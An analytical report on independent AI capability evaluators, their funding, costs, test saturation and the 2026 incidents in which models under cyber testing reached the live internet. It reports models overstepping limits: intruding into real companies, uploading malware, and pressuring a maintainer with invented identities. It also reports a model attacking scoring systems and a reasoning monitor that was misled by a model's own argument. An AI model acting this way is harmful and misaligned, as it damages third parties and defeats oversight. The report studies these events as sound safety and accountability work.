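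Every major developer has cited SecureBio's tests, so biology also has a dominant evaluator, despite its much smaller workforce. This is another reason to doubt that the number of hackers determines the number of suppliers. Both fields have the same few customers, each of which must trust an outsider with an unreleased product, and there may be enough work for only one or two specialist firms in each field. The evidence for this explanation is circumstantial, because developers seldom say how they choose evaluators, but it fits both fields better than a shortage of hackers does.

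One advantage of using a single supplier is that Irregular can put successive models through the same challenges, so a higher score is more likely to come from a better model than from a change in the test. But if Irregular's staff overlook a danger, competing developers may all miss it. An error in one of its test environments could also affect several developers at once. Hiring a second firm would reduce these risks only if that firm wrote its own tests.

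### Who pays the evaluators

Irregular gets its money from venture capital and client fees, but neither it nor Sequoia has said how much of its revenue comes from AI developers. Sequoia expects much of the firm's growth to come from protecting ordinary businesses as they adopt AI.

Irregular has reasons both to understate and to overstate the risks it finds. A developer that disliked its findings could hire someone else for the next model, which gives the firm a reason to be gentle. It also sells defences against AI attacks, and an alarming result could help it sell more. There is no reason to expect these pressures to cancel out. The main protection is that someone else can often rerun a successful exploit to confirm that it works, but this would not reveal whether Irregular had left out a harder test or described the result too dramatically.

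SecureBio has more kinds of income. Mueller and Donoughe list a multi-year grant from Coefficient Giving, a philanthropic funder, and licence fees and evaluation projects from AI developers. SecureBio also has a research contract with CAISI and takes part in a contract to provide biological evaluations for the European Union's AI Office. Mueller and Donoughe also mention several grants from the "Foundation Model Forum", apparently meaning the Frontier Model Forum, an industry nonprofit. They give no amounts, so outsiders can't tell how much SecureBio depends on the companies whose models it tests.

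The Coefficient Giving grant probably contributes most to SecureBio's independence from AI developers, because it lets SecureBio keep its staff even if a developer cancels a project. But philanthropists have their own interests, and a funder that already worries about biological catastrophe may be more willing to renew a grant to an organisation that keeps finding evidence of the danger.

SecureBio's money from the Frontier Model Forum still comes from the industry, but one unhappy member could cut it off less easily than a direct payment. Licences tie SecureBio more closely to individual developers, though selling the same test to several of them makes it less dependent on any one. The government contracts further reduce its dependence on the industry, but a new administration might change its priorities or cancel the work.

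SecureBio's work on making models safer creates a different conflict. It has given developers training data, as well as lists of dangerous topics to remove from what their models learn. Mueller and Donoughe report that this material went into the design of several leading models. If SecureBio later tests one of those models, it is partly judging its own advice, like an accountant auditing a company they have also advised. SecureBio's knowledge of the safeguards may help it find their weaknesses, but SecureBio also has a reason to hope that they worked.

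SecureBio found that an early version of GPT-6.2 Astra refused only 2.1% of requests for help with evading the safety checks on DNA orders when OpenAI switched off the separate filters that block dangerous biology requests. Earlier models tested this way had refused all of them. SecureBio told OpenAI, which supplied a new version that refused every request. SecureBio published an account of the episode on December 2, about two weeks after the model's release.

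This is good evidence that an evaluator whose clients are developers can report an unwelcome result and get the model changed. SecureBio also kept control of its methods, although OpenAI suggested ways to bring out the model's full ability. SecureBio reviewed its own work against AEF-1, a standard for independent AI assessments. OpenAI still chose which versions to provide and when, which limited what SecureBio could report on.

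Gray Swan separates its public tests from its private work for AI developers. It pays for the public tests itself, keeps editorial control over the findings and publishes a conflict-of-interest policy. The separation is incomplete because developers also pay Gray Swan for private tests, and because it built 12 of the 17 public benchmarks with Nvidia, which sells chips to AI developers. But anyone can examine the published results, so favouritism is easier to detect than in a confidential report.

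### What government institutes add

The UK AI Security Institute can spend months on a test without first finding a client to pay for it. The institute spent five months building Zero Energy, a simulated company network, according to Engadget's *OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra cracks UK's hardest cybersecurity test in five hours*. Unlike the institute's earlier ranges, Zero Energy had no planted route, so the model had to find its own way in. The builders predicted that no model released in 2026 would succeed, but GPT-6.2 Astra did so in all 12 attempts, the fastest in 5 hours and 18 minutes.

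A government can also act on such a result. Britain's National Cyber Security Centre, which advises organisations on defending their computers, warned that some British businesses' networks could now be vulnerable. It recommended taking outdated systems offline and treating any assessment of cyber risk from 2025 or earlier as out of date. Businesses would have had less reason to follow the same advice from a private evaluator.

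In biology, the institute contributes studies that a developer might not pay for before a single release, such as wet-lab checks of AI-written protocols and an uplift study with non-experts. Because it tests models from several companies, it can also study how model abilities change over time without relying on one company's tests.

CAISI gives developers a way to draw on American government knowledge. It carried out a biological assessment of GPT-5.5 for OpenAI, in addition to SecureBio's. Government staff with the right clearances can consult intelligence on biological threats that a private evaluator cannot see, though a developer may learn only their conclusion. In cyber, OpenAI reported in 2025 that CAISI had found two previously unknown security flaws in ChatGPT Agent, a product that operates a computer for its user. That work tested how well the product resisted attack, not how well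 the model could attack others.

Both governments also draw on the private evaluators. CAISI has a research contract with SecureBio, so the US government and AI developers sometimes pay the same biologists. The British government uses Irregular's SOLVE ratings. If a developer's reports from Irregular and the UK institute both rely on SOLVE, they could contain the same mistakes about which tasks are hard.

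## What the assessments cost in money and time

OpenAI gives no price for the outside tests of Astra, and neither does Irregular's report on them, so a cost comparison has to rely on salaries, public tenders and the advertised price of running a model. These suggest that cost depends more on the testing method than on the field. For instance, reusing a set of biology questions costs less than building a hard cyber environment.

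A simple formula separates the cost of building a test from the cost of using it:

cost per model tested = F/n + v

F is the cost of building the test, n is the number of models it can be used on before it no longer distinguishes between them, and v is the cost of testing one more model. F covers task writing, the test environment and expert baselines. v covers model usage, grading and most of the costs of a human trial. Security adds to both, because a developer has to build an isolated system once and then monitor every run.

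### What testers pay for

Expert time makes up much of F. Evaluators seldom publish their hourly rates, but salaries give a rough lower limit. The median pay of American information security analysts is about $60 an hour. At that rate, the 5,000 hours of work behind SRE-Bench would cost about $300,000 in wages alone. The salary SecureBio advertised for a bioinformatics engineer comes to $53 to $72 an hour, so ordinary technical staff seem to cost about the same in both fields. A leading exploit developer or threat expert would presumably charge far more.

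Cyber environments vary greatly in cost, as Ghanem (2025) explained in *Cyber Range Design at UK AISI*, drawing on his work at the UK AI Security Institute (AISI). A capture-the-flag task may need only a few small Linux systems that can all connect to one another. A realistic range needs firewalls, several operating systems, false trails and security monitoring. A document on one machine may also have to contain a believable clue about another. Software can generate ranges, but it has trouble producing a coherent story across machines, so people have to design much of the range by hand.

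Expert baselines are sometimes free in cyber, because hundreds of people may have attempted a public hacking competition, and their times show how hard each task is. Private tasks have no such records. AISI has timed experts on over a third of its narrow cyber tasks, which test single skills, and relies on experts' estimates for the rest. In biology, OpenAI had to recruit its own panels. If the 19 scientists on one panel each worked an eight-hour day at $60 an hour, the baseline would have cost about $9,000, much less than writing a large set of questions.

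Model usage has the clearest published prices. Developers charge by the token (a word or part of a word). AISI's *How Far Behind the Frontier are Leading Open Weight Models on Cyber?* puts a cyber-range run of 100 million tokens at about $85 for Claude Opus 4.5 or 4.6. The same run cost an estimated $46 with GLM-5.2 and $1.19 with DeepSeek V4-Pro, both of which anyone can download. These figures use the developers' advertised prices, and AISI's actual bills for the downloadable models may have differed.

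Newer models can cost less per success. Irregular estimated that each success with Astra cost about a third as much as one with GPT-5.6 Sol, assuming the same price per token. But evaluators have given models larger budgets, and AISI found that results on its ranges were still improving at 100 million tokens. An evaluator trying to measure a model's maximum ability may therefore spend more on each new model, even though each success costs less.

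Software does much of the grading cheaply in both fields, but human graders are still useful in cyber. Ghanem said in 2025 that having people judge malware written by models was the fastest way for AISI to get a useful result.

Security costs are harder to estimate. For Astra, OpenAI encrypted saved versions of the model and monitored every run in which it used tools, with people on call to stop it. OpenAI gives no price for these measures.

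### A cyber example: "The Last Ones"

AISI's range "The Last Ones" imitates a company network with about 20 machines in four sections. The attack has 32 steps, from exploring the network to taking it over, and AISI estimates that a human expert would need about 20 hours to complete it. *Cyber Ranges for AI*, by the security firm SpecterOps, quotes a statement in which AISI credits the firm with helping to design and build its ranges. The price of the work is undisclosed.

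Suppose, for illustration, that the range took 5,000 hours to build, as SRE-Bench did, at $60 an hour. F is then $300,000. Ten runs at $85 each cost $850, and a 40-hour week spent checking the records adds $2,400, so v is $3,250. AISI has reported results on the range for at least 12 models. With n at 12, the cost per model is:

$300,000/12 + $3,250 = $28,250

If the range had served only four models, the cost would have been $78,250 per model. The number of building hours is a guess and could be wrong by a large factor. Doubling the price of tokens, by contrast, would add only $850 per model.

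Models soon began to finish the range. AISI's *Our evaluation of Claude Mythos Preview’s cyber capabilities*, from April 2026, reports that Mythos Preview was the first to do so, in three of ten attempts. The model completed 22 steps on average, while the next best, Opus 4.6, completed 16. AISI's *How fast is autonomous AI cyber capability advancing?* reports that by May a newer version of Mythos Preview had finished in six of ten attempts and GPT-5.5 in three of ten, although The Decoder's *GPT-5.5 matches Claude Mythos in cyber attack tests* had earlier reported two successes for GPT-5.5.

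Ten attempts are too few to reliably distinguish a model that succeeds 20% of the time from one that succeeds 30% of the time. Running 100 would be a cheap way to make the result more precise. At $85 a run, they would cost $8,500, probably far less than building the range, though they would also take more computing and staff time.

### A biological example: 153 novices in a laboratory

Hong, Kleinman and colleagues (2026) ran an uplift trial in a wet lab, reported in *Measuring Mid-2025 LLM-Assistance on Novice Performance in Biology*. They randomly assigned 153 people with little or no laboratory experience, most of them undergraduates, to two groups. One group of 77 could use leading models from Anthropic, Google DeepMind and OpenAI as well as the internet, while the other 76 people had only the internet.

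The participants worked alone on five tasks that together imitated making a virus from a known genetic sequence. The three core tasks were growing human cells, assembling pieces of DNA and producing a harmless virus. Staff gave safety training but no technical instruction, and participants had to pick the right materials from a list that included irrelevant ones. Only four people in the group with AI (5.2%) completed all three core tasks, compared with five (6.6%) in the group without it. Since so few finished, a trial of this size could easily have missed a real benefit, and a more conclusive trial would have cost more.

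The trial ran from June 26 to August 22, 2025, in 39 sessions of four hours each. Ten of the paper's 12 authors worked at Active Site, an organisation in Cambridge, Massachusetts. Two coordinators carried samples to staff who didn't know which group had produced them. An independent statistician assigned participants to groups, and a committee of three decided which participants had attended enough sessions. An advisory board considered the design and the risks of publishing the results.

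Hong and colleagues name three funders (the Frontier Model Forum, Sentinel Bio and the David and Lucile Packard Foundation) but give no budget. Participants received an hourly wage and a completion bonus, both undisclosed. They attended an average of 37 sessions each, for a combined total of about 22,600 hours. Few of those hours required rare expertise. The trial needed specialist advice, but much of its expense must have come from keeping a large group of beginners in a laboratory for eight weeks.

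For an illustrative budget, assume that participants cost $20 an hour, or about $450,000 in total. Ten staff for four months at $7,500 a month would add $300,000, and laboratory space, equipment and materials might add $250,000. These make v $1 million. If designing the trial cost another $200,000 and the design served only once, the total would be:

$200,000/1 + $1,000,000 = $1.2 million

Running 12 trials with the same design would still cost about $1.02 million per trial. Each trial needs new participants, because someone who has spent eight weeks growing cells is no longer a novice. The $1.2 million spent on this trial paid for one comparison between a group of models and the internet, and because participants could switch freely between models, the result can't be attributed to any one model.

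A biological question set has very different costs. If 156 questions took ten hours each to write and review, and 12 experts spent ten hours each on the baseline, the work would cost about $100,000 at $60 an hour. Testing another model on the finished set might then cost $500, including a few hours to check the results. The table compares all three examples. Only the $85 price per range run comes directly from a source.

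| Illustrative test | F | v | Cost per model if n = 1 | Cost per model if n = 12 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Biological question set | $100,000 | $500 | $100,500 | $8,833 |
| Cyber range | $300,000 | $3,250 | $303,250 | $28,250 |
| Wet-lab trial | $200,000 | $1,000,000 | $1,200,000 | $1,016,667 |

A cyber trial with 153 novices would also be expensive. Ghanem said AISI had cut back on human studies of fraud and deceptive emails because the evidence for those risks was already fairly good. Cyber evaluators can usually avoid the cost of participants by letting the model attack on its own, but biological evaluators have no equally direct substitute for novices.

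### The delay before a result

Hong and colleagues published their study on February 18, 2026, almost six months after the last session and nearly eight months after the first. Participants had mostly used models available in June 2025, although GPT-5 arrived in the seventh week and Claude Opus 4.1 in the last. By the time the paper appeared, Anthropic had released Claude Opus 4.6 and OpenAI had released GPT-5.3-Codex.

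A developer could not wait eight months for such a trial before every release. SecureBio delivered its preliminary findings on GPT-6.2 Astra four days after getting access. Bengio, Clare and colleagues (2026) describe the wider problem as an "evidence dilemma" for policymakers, since evidence about the risks of AI systems emerges slowly while the systems improve quickly. A trial can still test whether good scores on question sets correspond to better laboratory work. Developers might also learn the results before the public does, because staff from several of them helped design and run the study.

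Another team could avoid some of the delay by reusing the trial's main outcome, which Hong and colleagues registered in advance, and their published analysis code. But nobody can grow cells much faster, and a shorter trial would give novices fewer chances to recover from mistakes.

### What governments have offered to pay

The EU's AI Office, which oversees the rules for general-purpose models, has sought outside help with testing in both fields through a tender. The Future of Life Institute's *The EU AI Act Newsletter #77* puts the tender at €9.08 million, divided into six lots. *Your AI safety org could get EU funding*, a post on the forum LessWrong, lists €2 million for cyber offence and €1.8 million for chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear (CBRN) risks. The cyber lot was about 11% larger, and only part of the CBRN lot was for biology.

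According to the European Commission's *Artificial Intelligence Act* tender notice, contractors in both fields would do similar work. They would hold workshops on possible threats, write private tests, adapt public ones and provide regular briefings. They would also carry out red teaming and uplift studies on request, though the amount of work could vary between lots.

These sums are weak evidence that the two kinds of assessment cost about the same. The Commission set them before receiving bids, and the final contract prices may differ. They also reflect what a buyer was willing to spend rather than what a thorough assessment would cost. In the illustration above, one wet-lab trial would use more than half of the CBRN money, so the contractor will probably have to rely on smaller studies or on tests without human participants.

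*FAR.AI Selected to Lead EU AI Act CBRN Risk Consortium* announced that a group led by the research organisation FAR.AI had won the CBRN lot. The group will provide threat models and benchmarks and assess leading models. SecureBio will develop the group's biological tests. The AI Office's safety unit has more than 40 staff, and Agence Europe's *40 of 140 staff members of European Commission’s AI Office* reports that most have technical backgrounds, particularly in cybersecurity. The office may therefore find it easier to check a cyber contractor's work than a biological one's.

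Hiring contractors also takes time. BABL AI's *EU AI Office Opens €9 Million Tender for GPAI Safety Monitoring* gives August 25, 2025, as the deadline for bids, and SecureBio (2026) announced its role on February 3, more than five months later. Contracts can also attract few bidders. SaferAI, another member of the group, submitted the only bid for a British government contract worth £63,542.92, awarded in October 2025. The notice on Find a Tender cites an "absence of competition for technical reason". A price agreed with a single bidder is weak evidence of what other suppliers would charge.

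### How quickly tests wear out

Once a test is saturated, it is no longer useful for assessing new models, so the cost of building it is spread over fewer models. OpenAI's system card for Astra shows that both cyber and biological tests are becoming less useful, though for different reasons.

| Test | Field | Astra's score | What OpenAI decided | Reason |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Internal capture-the-flag tasks | Cyber | Not given | Retired | Saturated |
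| CVE-Bench | Cyber | Not given | Retired | Saturated |
| VulnLMP | Cyber | Not given | Retired | OpenAI preferred newer tests and expert assessments |
| Tacit knowledge, 60 questions | Biology | 63.3% | Considering retirement | Possibly saturated |
| Unpublished procedures, 156 questions | Biology | 48.4% | Considering retirement | Possibly approaching saturation |
| Protein binding | Biology | 0% | Retired | Limitations, including a leaked clue |
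| DNA design | Biology | 11.3% | Retired | Used another model's predictions as the correct answers |

OpenAI uses the 156 questions to see whether a model passes an expert threshold of 36.4%. Once every new model passes, the result is unlikely to change a decision about safeguards. The test is therefore nearly saturated for that purpose, even though Astra answered fewer than half of the questions correctly. It could remain useful to someone measuring scientific progress.

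OpenAI dropped the protein binding and DNA design tests because it no longer trusted them, even though Astra was far from saturating either. A fault can therefore lead developers to retire a test long before models master it.

Cyber benchmarks can become too easy within months. Astra got the maximum score on ExploitBench four months after the benchmark's publication, and it solved almost all of SRE-Bench in the first OpenAI card to include that test. It also averaged 100% in two of the three categories of Irregular's short Atomic Challenges, but 52% in the third, evading detection, which was about the same as GPT-5.6 Sol.

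AISI has kept its narrow cyber tasks useful by limiting each attempt to 2.5 million tokens. Without the limit, models succeed too often for AISI to estimate how long a task they can handle. Even with it, Mythos Preview completed the six longest tasks on every attempt. The limit gives AISI more usable tasks without having to build new ones, but it also makes AISI's figures understate what a model could do with more tokens.

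AISI expects that ranges without defenders will stop distinguishing between the strongest models, and RAND's *AI agents put offensive cyber within reach of novices* also calls for tests with active defenders. Adding defenders raises F but doesn't guarantee that a range will stay useful for long. AISI worked on Zero Energy for five months, and GPT-6.2 Astra quickly exhausted it. An exhausted range may still be useful for testing weaker models. On "The Last Ones", GLM-5.2 kept pace with Opus 4.6 until step 11 and then stalled, which helped AISI estimate how far behind downloadable models were.

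### Who can replace them faster

Cyber evaluators have a steady supply of material for new tests because researchers keep disclosing software flaws. OpenAI's updated version of ExploitBench used flaws disclosed as recently as August 2026, and the company reported Astra's results on September 3. OpenAI also built Sandbox Bench, a set of 22 challenges on software similar to its internal systems. Astra solved ten and GPT-5.6 Sol solved one, so the test can still distinguish between strong models.

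Evaluators can also buy tests. SpecterOps offers dozens of ready-made scenarios as well as custom ones. SiliconANGLE's *Hack The Box debuts HTB AI Range* (2025) reported that Hack The Box, a security training company, launched a range for AI agents and human defenders in December 2025. The company advertises thousands of continuously updated targets, but that number doesn't show how many would challenge a leading model. Ghanem found that ranges built to train people often gave the player too few choices, so AISI built its own.

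Ordinary scientists can write more laboratory questions fairly quickly, but tests based on unpublished experiments take longer to replace. OpenAI avoided commissioning new experiments for its latest such tests by using work its collaborators had already done, though it still had to find scientists who would share their data.

Offensive security professionals can therefore probably replace most cyber tests faster than biologists can replace tests based on experiments, though their advantage is smaller for the hardest cyber ranges. Irregular's *Introducing SOLVE+* estimates that a full cyber operation can take an expert weeks or months. At $60 an hour, one person's month-long attempt would cost about $10,000, and a useful baseline would need several people. Ghanem thought that good ranges were rare partly because the people able to build them were busy defending real networks, and he considered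 that "probably a good thing".

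## How far the cyber results can be trusted

When a model breaks into a program during a test, someone who distrusts the tester can often repeat the attack to see whether it works. This makes cyber results unusually easy to check, but the tests can still be unsafe to run. In the first seven months of 2026, models under test entered the systems of real companies, and neither the developers nor the firm that built the tests noticed for months.

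### Results that other people can check

While Irregular was testing Astra, the model found a previously unknown flaw in several versions of a widely used open-source database program, including the latest, and wrote an exploit that ran its own code on the server. Irregular is reporting this and the other new flaws to the organisations responsible for the software. They have no reason to overstate the model's ability, and will probably want to reproduce an attack before they fix the flaw. Irregular is withholding the technical details because the flaws may still be present in systems in use, so everyone else has to rely on its description for now.

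Outsiders can also check a developer's result on a public benchmark such as ExploitBench by running it on the model themselves. This is harder with Astra because OpenAI published results for the version available through Daybreak Blue, its access scheme for defensive security work, and not for the version most customers get. An outsider with an ordinary account would probably get refusals and a lower score, which would be little help in checking OpenAI's figure.

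### What a high score leaves open

Astra might have seen the answers to the public version of ExploitBench during training, so OpenAI made a newer, private version with 20 recent flaws. On the private version, Astra still ran its own code much more often than GPT-5.6 Sol and used far less text. Memorized answers therefore can't explain the whole difference between the two models. But outsiders can't run the private version to check the results.

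Many simulated networks also have no defenders who might notice the attack and disconnect the machine. They therefore test the skills that have improved most but not the ability to evade detection, at which Astra barely improved on GPT-5.6 Sol.

Even an accurate score has to be connected to an estimate of harm. *Toward Risk Thresholds for AI-Enabled Cyber Threats* (Jackson, Raman and colleagues, 2026) found that many cyber thresholds rely only on benchmarks or narrow scenarios and have little connection to evidence about real attacks. It proposed using a Bayesian network, a model that links uncertain factors by probability. For example, if a test raised the estimate of how convincing a model's fraudulent emails are, the network would calculate how much this raises the expected harm. The method forces people to state their assumptions, but they still have to supply the probabilities, which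 may be little better than guesses for new kinds of attack.

Cyber evaluators can at least compare their test results with real crimes. Jackson and colleagues cite an investigation in which Anthropic found that a Chinese state-sponsored group had used AI to carry out 80% to 90% of the tactical work in a spying campaign. If a benchmark had rated the same model incapable of such work, the campaign would have been good evidence against the benchmark.

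Some security experts doubt that human testers can keep up. In an Indian Express article, Katie Moussouris, head of Luta Security, which helps companies look for software flaws, said that testing AI models was a bit like the blind leading the blind, because even their makers don't fully know what they can do. Jeffrey Ladish of Palisade Research said new models were entering the "superhuman domain".

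The concern about testers' skill applies more to a model's failures than to its successes. A tester can confirm that an exploit works without being able to write it. But if the model fails, a tester who is less skilled than the model may not know whether the target was secure or the model needed more time or better tools. A less skilled tester is also less able to predict what the model will try, and therefore to contain it.

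### How models got out of Irregular's tests

Irregular built capture-the-flag tests that several developers used. Some of the machines in Anthropic's tests were online, although Anthropic understood that they had no internet access and told Claude so in its prompts. Anthropic and Irregular had misunderstood each other about the set-up, and neither knew it.

Anthropic found out because of a separate accident. On July 21, OpenAI disclosed that its own models had broken into Hugging Face, which led Anthropic to check its own records for anything similar. It began on July 23 and stopped all its cyber evaluations that day, after finding runs in which Claude might have got online. Anthropic's *Investigating three real-world incidents in our cybersecurity evaluations* (2026) reports that six of the 141,006 runs in which Claude could have had internet access led to unauthorised access, in three incidents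 involving three organisations.

In four of the six runs, models attacked the same company, whose web address happened to match the name of a fictional target. Claude Opus 4.7 got into a database with several hundred rows of the company's live data. In another run, Mythos 5 uploaded malware to a public code library, and 15 outside computers ran it during the hour or so it was available. In the remaining run, an internal research model entered a third company's system and stopped when it worked out that the system was real.

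Anthropic notified Irregular and the three organisations on July 27. It reached two of them, and neither had noticed the intrusion, so a test range without defenders is apparently sometimes realistic.

Irregular told OpenAI about a similar incident on July 29. OpenAI (2026) announced on August 4 that one of its models had entered a real website whose name matched that of a fictional target. Meta then reported an incident too. According to Infosecurity Magazine's *Meta Joins OpenAI and Anthropic in Reporting AI Exploit Incident*, a mistake by Irregular had given one of Meta's models internet access, and the model had exploited a flaw in another organisation's service.

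Google's Gemini broke into three companies in May, but this did not become public until September, when Sabin's *Google is the latest AI lab with a security testing mishap* (2026) and other news stories reported it. An Irregular spokesperson quoted in Republic World's *Google Gemini Hacked 3 Companies in Cybersecurity Test* said Irregular had told all the affected developers in late July. According to ETV Bharat's *Google Confirms Gemini AI Hacked Three Companies During Cybersecurity Test* (2026), Google said it had no need to announce the break-ins because its safety checks had worked and Gemini had stopped itself each time. This defence is weak because Gemini stopped only after it had got in.

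| Developer | When it happened | How the developer learned | When the public learned |
|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic | January 2026 (one incident); April onwards (three incidents) | Its own review of test records | July 30 (three incidents); September (the fourth) |
| OpenAI | No date given | Irregular told it on July 29 | August 4 |
| Meta | No date given | Irregular told it | August |
| Google | May 2026 | Irregular told it in late July | September 18 |

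Anthropic's first search for incidents missed the fourth one. The AI agent it used to pick out the relevant records overlooked some tests that also had internet access. Anthropic found these tests in August while preparing material for METR, which had agreed to investigate independently. They included a January run in which an early version of Claude Opus 4.6 had attacked real systems, bringing the total to seven runs. Anthropic then searched about 481 million records from many kinds of testing and training, had Claude review the 9.2 million that looked suspicious, and found nothing else as serious.

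### Irregular's explanation and its critics

Irregular's *Addressing Recent Incidents*, published in August, focuses on the company whose name matched the fictional target's. Irregular normally checks that an invented name is not already in use, but this company's domain was not widely known and the check missed it. The model's instructions gave the addresses of the simulated target, and almost every run stayed inside the simulation.

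Irregular also explained why nobody had noticed the incidents. Hacking tests are designed to fill their logs with hostile activity, so ordinary monitoring tools raise alarms about behaviour the testers want to see. The incidents occurred in fewer than 1 in 10,000 advanced simulations, usually after hundreds of steps. Irregular typically had 48 to 72 hours to complete an evaluation of thousands of simulations.

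The company argued that its customers' disclosures all concerned one underlying issue in a single scenario and were "not materially separate incidents". But Anthropic had described three fictional scenarios. One wrong network setting could have affected all three, but it would still have led to break-ins at several organisations.

Alan Woodward, a computer scientist at the University of Surrey, made a similar objection in The Record's *Irregular faces criticism over ‘spin’ in AI hacking postmortem*. He also thought Irregular had given incompatible explanations for the matching name, blaming a human oversight, the domain's obscurity and the continual appearance of new domains. Irregular promised to recheck names before each run, which Woodward said would directly address only the last explanation. He may have been a little harsh, because a second check could also catch a name that staff had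 missed.

Woodward's more serious complaint was that Irregular gave no dates, named nobody responsible for the repairs and set no standard by which outsiders could judge them. "Nothing in the post is falsifiable by an outside reader," he said. For example, readers can't convert the figure of 1 in 10,000 into a number of incidents without knowing how many simulations Irregular ran. The Record also complained that Irregular hadn't said whether it notified the affected organisations. Irregular did say it had ensured they were notified, but it didn't say when or how many there were.

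Irregular's chief executive, Dan Lahav, later told a conference in London that human error and time pressure were to blame. According to Bloomberg, he said that staff had not set up the isolation controls as intended and that the models had not bypassed any safeguards. He called the fix "actually very straightforward" and said Irregular had completed it the same day.

The fault may well have been easy to fix, but Irregular's tests had been giving models access to the internet since at least January. It came to light in July only because somebody else's accident prompted Anthropic to look. Lahav explains how the fault arose better than why it lasted so long.

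Anthropic has also become less willing to blame the set-up alone. In July it said the incidents were closer to operational failures than to failures of the model's training. Its later assessment found that Mythos 5 had been reckless and had interpreted evidence in ways that justified continuing. When researchers restarted the model from points within the original run and made it clearer that the internet was real, it behaved much the same and stopped only when the evidence was unambiguous. In a simulated version of the incident, Mythos 5 took a severely harmful action about 80% of the time, compared with about 30% for Opus 5 and Mythos 5.1. Anthropic still believes that proper isolation would have prevented all four incidents, so Lahav is right about what would have stopped them, but the models' behaviour made the consequences of the mistake much worse.

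### What the failures show about staffing

Cyber evaluators can recruit from a large profession, and Irregular advertises some of its rarest skills. None of Irregular's known mistakes resulted from a lack of those skills. Avoiding them required someone to confirm that a network was closed, agree the set-up with the client and notice when a model went somewhere it shouldn't. A system administrator could do much of this, perhaps as well as a brilliant exploit developer. Justin Elze, chief technology officer of the security consultancy TrustedSec, told The Record that Irregular should have solved its monitoring problem before it offered the service.

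Lack of time was probably a bigger problem than lack of talent. Staff who have two or three days for thousands of simulations have little time to read the records, and the important event may come hundreds of steps into a run. More hackers could read more records, but adding them would not give anyone longer to check the network before the test began.

Sharing a supplier made the mistake worse, because one firm's fault affected four competing developers. The Next Web's *Anthropic scanned 481 million transcripts to find four models* describes this as a problem in the evaluation supply chain. But sharing also meant that once Anthropic had found the fault, Irregular could warn its other clients within days, whereas developers with separate suppliers would each have had to discover their own faults.

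OpenAI's own tests are evidence against having developers do cyber assessments themselves. According to OpenAI's *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026), models in an internal evaluation got around the controls meant to keep them offline and compromised parts of OpenAI's research systems as well as Hugging Face's.

The British government's AISI had an incident in the same month. AISI's *Incident Report* covers 122 runs of a cyber-range exercise with seven models. In ten of those runs, AISI counted a total of 19 unauthorised actions on the live internet, 17 by Mythos 5 and two by GPT-5.6 Sol. In the worst case, Mythos 5 tried to get malicious code into a public software project and used invented identities to pressure its maintainer. The maintainer refused the code, and AISI found no evidence of resulting harm.

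AISI had given the models internet access so that they could download tools, as a human attacker would, but had not told them to leave outside people and systems alone. In some runs, a mistake in the instructions also led the model to treat the task as impossible within the permitted limits. The activity began on July 25, and general security monitoring detected it on July 28. AISI had no system for watching this evaluation as it ran, but stopped the tests within about an hour of the alert.

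The share of affected runs was far higher at AISI (about 8%) than in Anthropic's review, but this doesn't show that AISI was more careless. AISI deliberately allowed internet access and set one hard task, while Anthropic's 141,006 runs covered many different tests. AISI also noticed the problem within three days, whereas Irregular took months.

AISI also published within about a week, reporting the number of runs and actions and naming the models. A public body has no clients to protect, which may have helped. But Anthropic gave similar detail about its own runs, so a private company can do the same. The evidence from 2026 suggests that the type of employer affected disclosure more than containment, though a handful of incidents is too few to be sure.

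### Whether the scores were wrong

An unsafe test can still produce an accurate score. If a model breaks into a simulated network by the expected route, the result is sound even if the machine had an internet connection the model never used. The seven runs Anthropic found are too few to change an average over many thousands. Irregular said the company with the matching name lacked several common protections and that most leading models could have broken into it, so the break-ins added little to what developers knew about their models' abilities.

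The set-up could have distorted scores in other ways. A model with unexpected internet access might look up information or download a tool, and so score higher than it would have offline. If it did this without attacking anyone, a search for break-ins might not find it.

Faulty tasks can make a model seem less capable than it is. In two of the incidents that Anthropic described in July, Claude turned to the internet after it had trouble reaching the simulated target. Anthropic's later assessment suggests that at least one exercise had no solution within its intended limits. A model that fails an impossible task may still have the skill the task was meant to measure. AISI's mistaken instructions could also have lowered scores, since a model that thinks the permitted route is closed may not try it.

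Irregular's August account and OpenAI's announcement don't include corrected scores. The corrections might be very small, but a developer that used the results to decide on safeguards would want to know how many runs had internet access, how many had an unreachable target, and how many ended in a break-in.

A model can also attack the test. OpenAI took the hardest tasks from ExploitGym and added bait to see whether a model would attack the surrounding security systems instead of solving the task. GPT-5.6 Sol, without its usual safeguards, tried this in 56% of the tests, while Astra never did. Because these tasks were unusually hard, the figure doesn't mean that half of GPT-5.6 Sol's ordinary results are suspect. But a model that stole the hidden string from the scoring system could get full marks, which is another reason to check how a model got in.

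The successes are therefore more trustworthy than the failures. If a software project's maintainers can reproduce a new flaw that Astra found in their code, the Irregular incidents don't cast doubt on that finding. Astra's failure on most of Irregular's hardest challenges is weaker evidence of safety, because a faulty set-up can look the same as a lack of ability.

### Contracts, records and closed networks

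Clients could ask for better records. A commentary in SC Media recommends that an evaluator keep a dated record of every run, including the version of the test environment, the network access actually in force, the permitted targets and the model's safeguards. An evaluator that later discovered a fault could then look up which runs it affected.

The commentary also proposes two contract terms. The first would require an evaluator to warn every client whose tests had used a faulty system, even if the fault was discovered during another client's test. The second would give clients the right to have their past runs checked for the fault. The evaluator would not need to reveal anything confidential about its other clients.

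These terms would have helped in 2026, when Anthropic had to search its records for signs of internet access and its first search missed an entire set of tests. With a reliable record of each run's network settings, it could have looked those tests up. The record would need to show what the network actually allowed, so someone would have to try the connection before the test starts. Anthropic and Irregular both had reason to write "no internet access" beside the affected tests, and a record that repeated this would have hidden the fault.

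Anthropic now sets requirements that outside partners must meet before they run unreleased models without cyber safeguards. OpenAI said it would review its own arrangements, including the conditions for stopping a test and the rules for reporting incidents. AISI is adding tighter network controls, monitoring that can block an action as it happens, and checks that each task can be solved by the intended route. These checks should make the scores more reliable as well as the tests safer.

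Evaluators disagree more about how much internet access to allow than about these measures. Irregular and AISI argue that some tests need it, because real attackers use the internet and a model without it may seem less capable than it is. One compromise is to let the model reach a short list of approved sites and block everything else. This makes the test somewhat less realistic, but it prevents the model from attacking companies whose systems are blocked.

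Monitoring is a less reliable substitute. Anthropic tested whether its newer monitors would have caught the earlier incidents. Monitors that can block an action as it happens reliably caught such behaviour. But another set, which reads a model's reasoning afterwards, would have missed the Mythos 5 incident because the model's argument that it was in a simulation led the monitor to the same conclusion.

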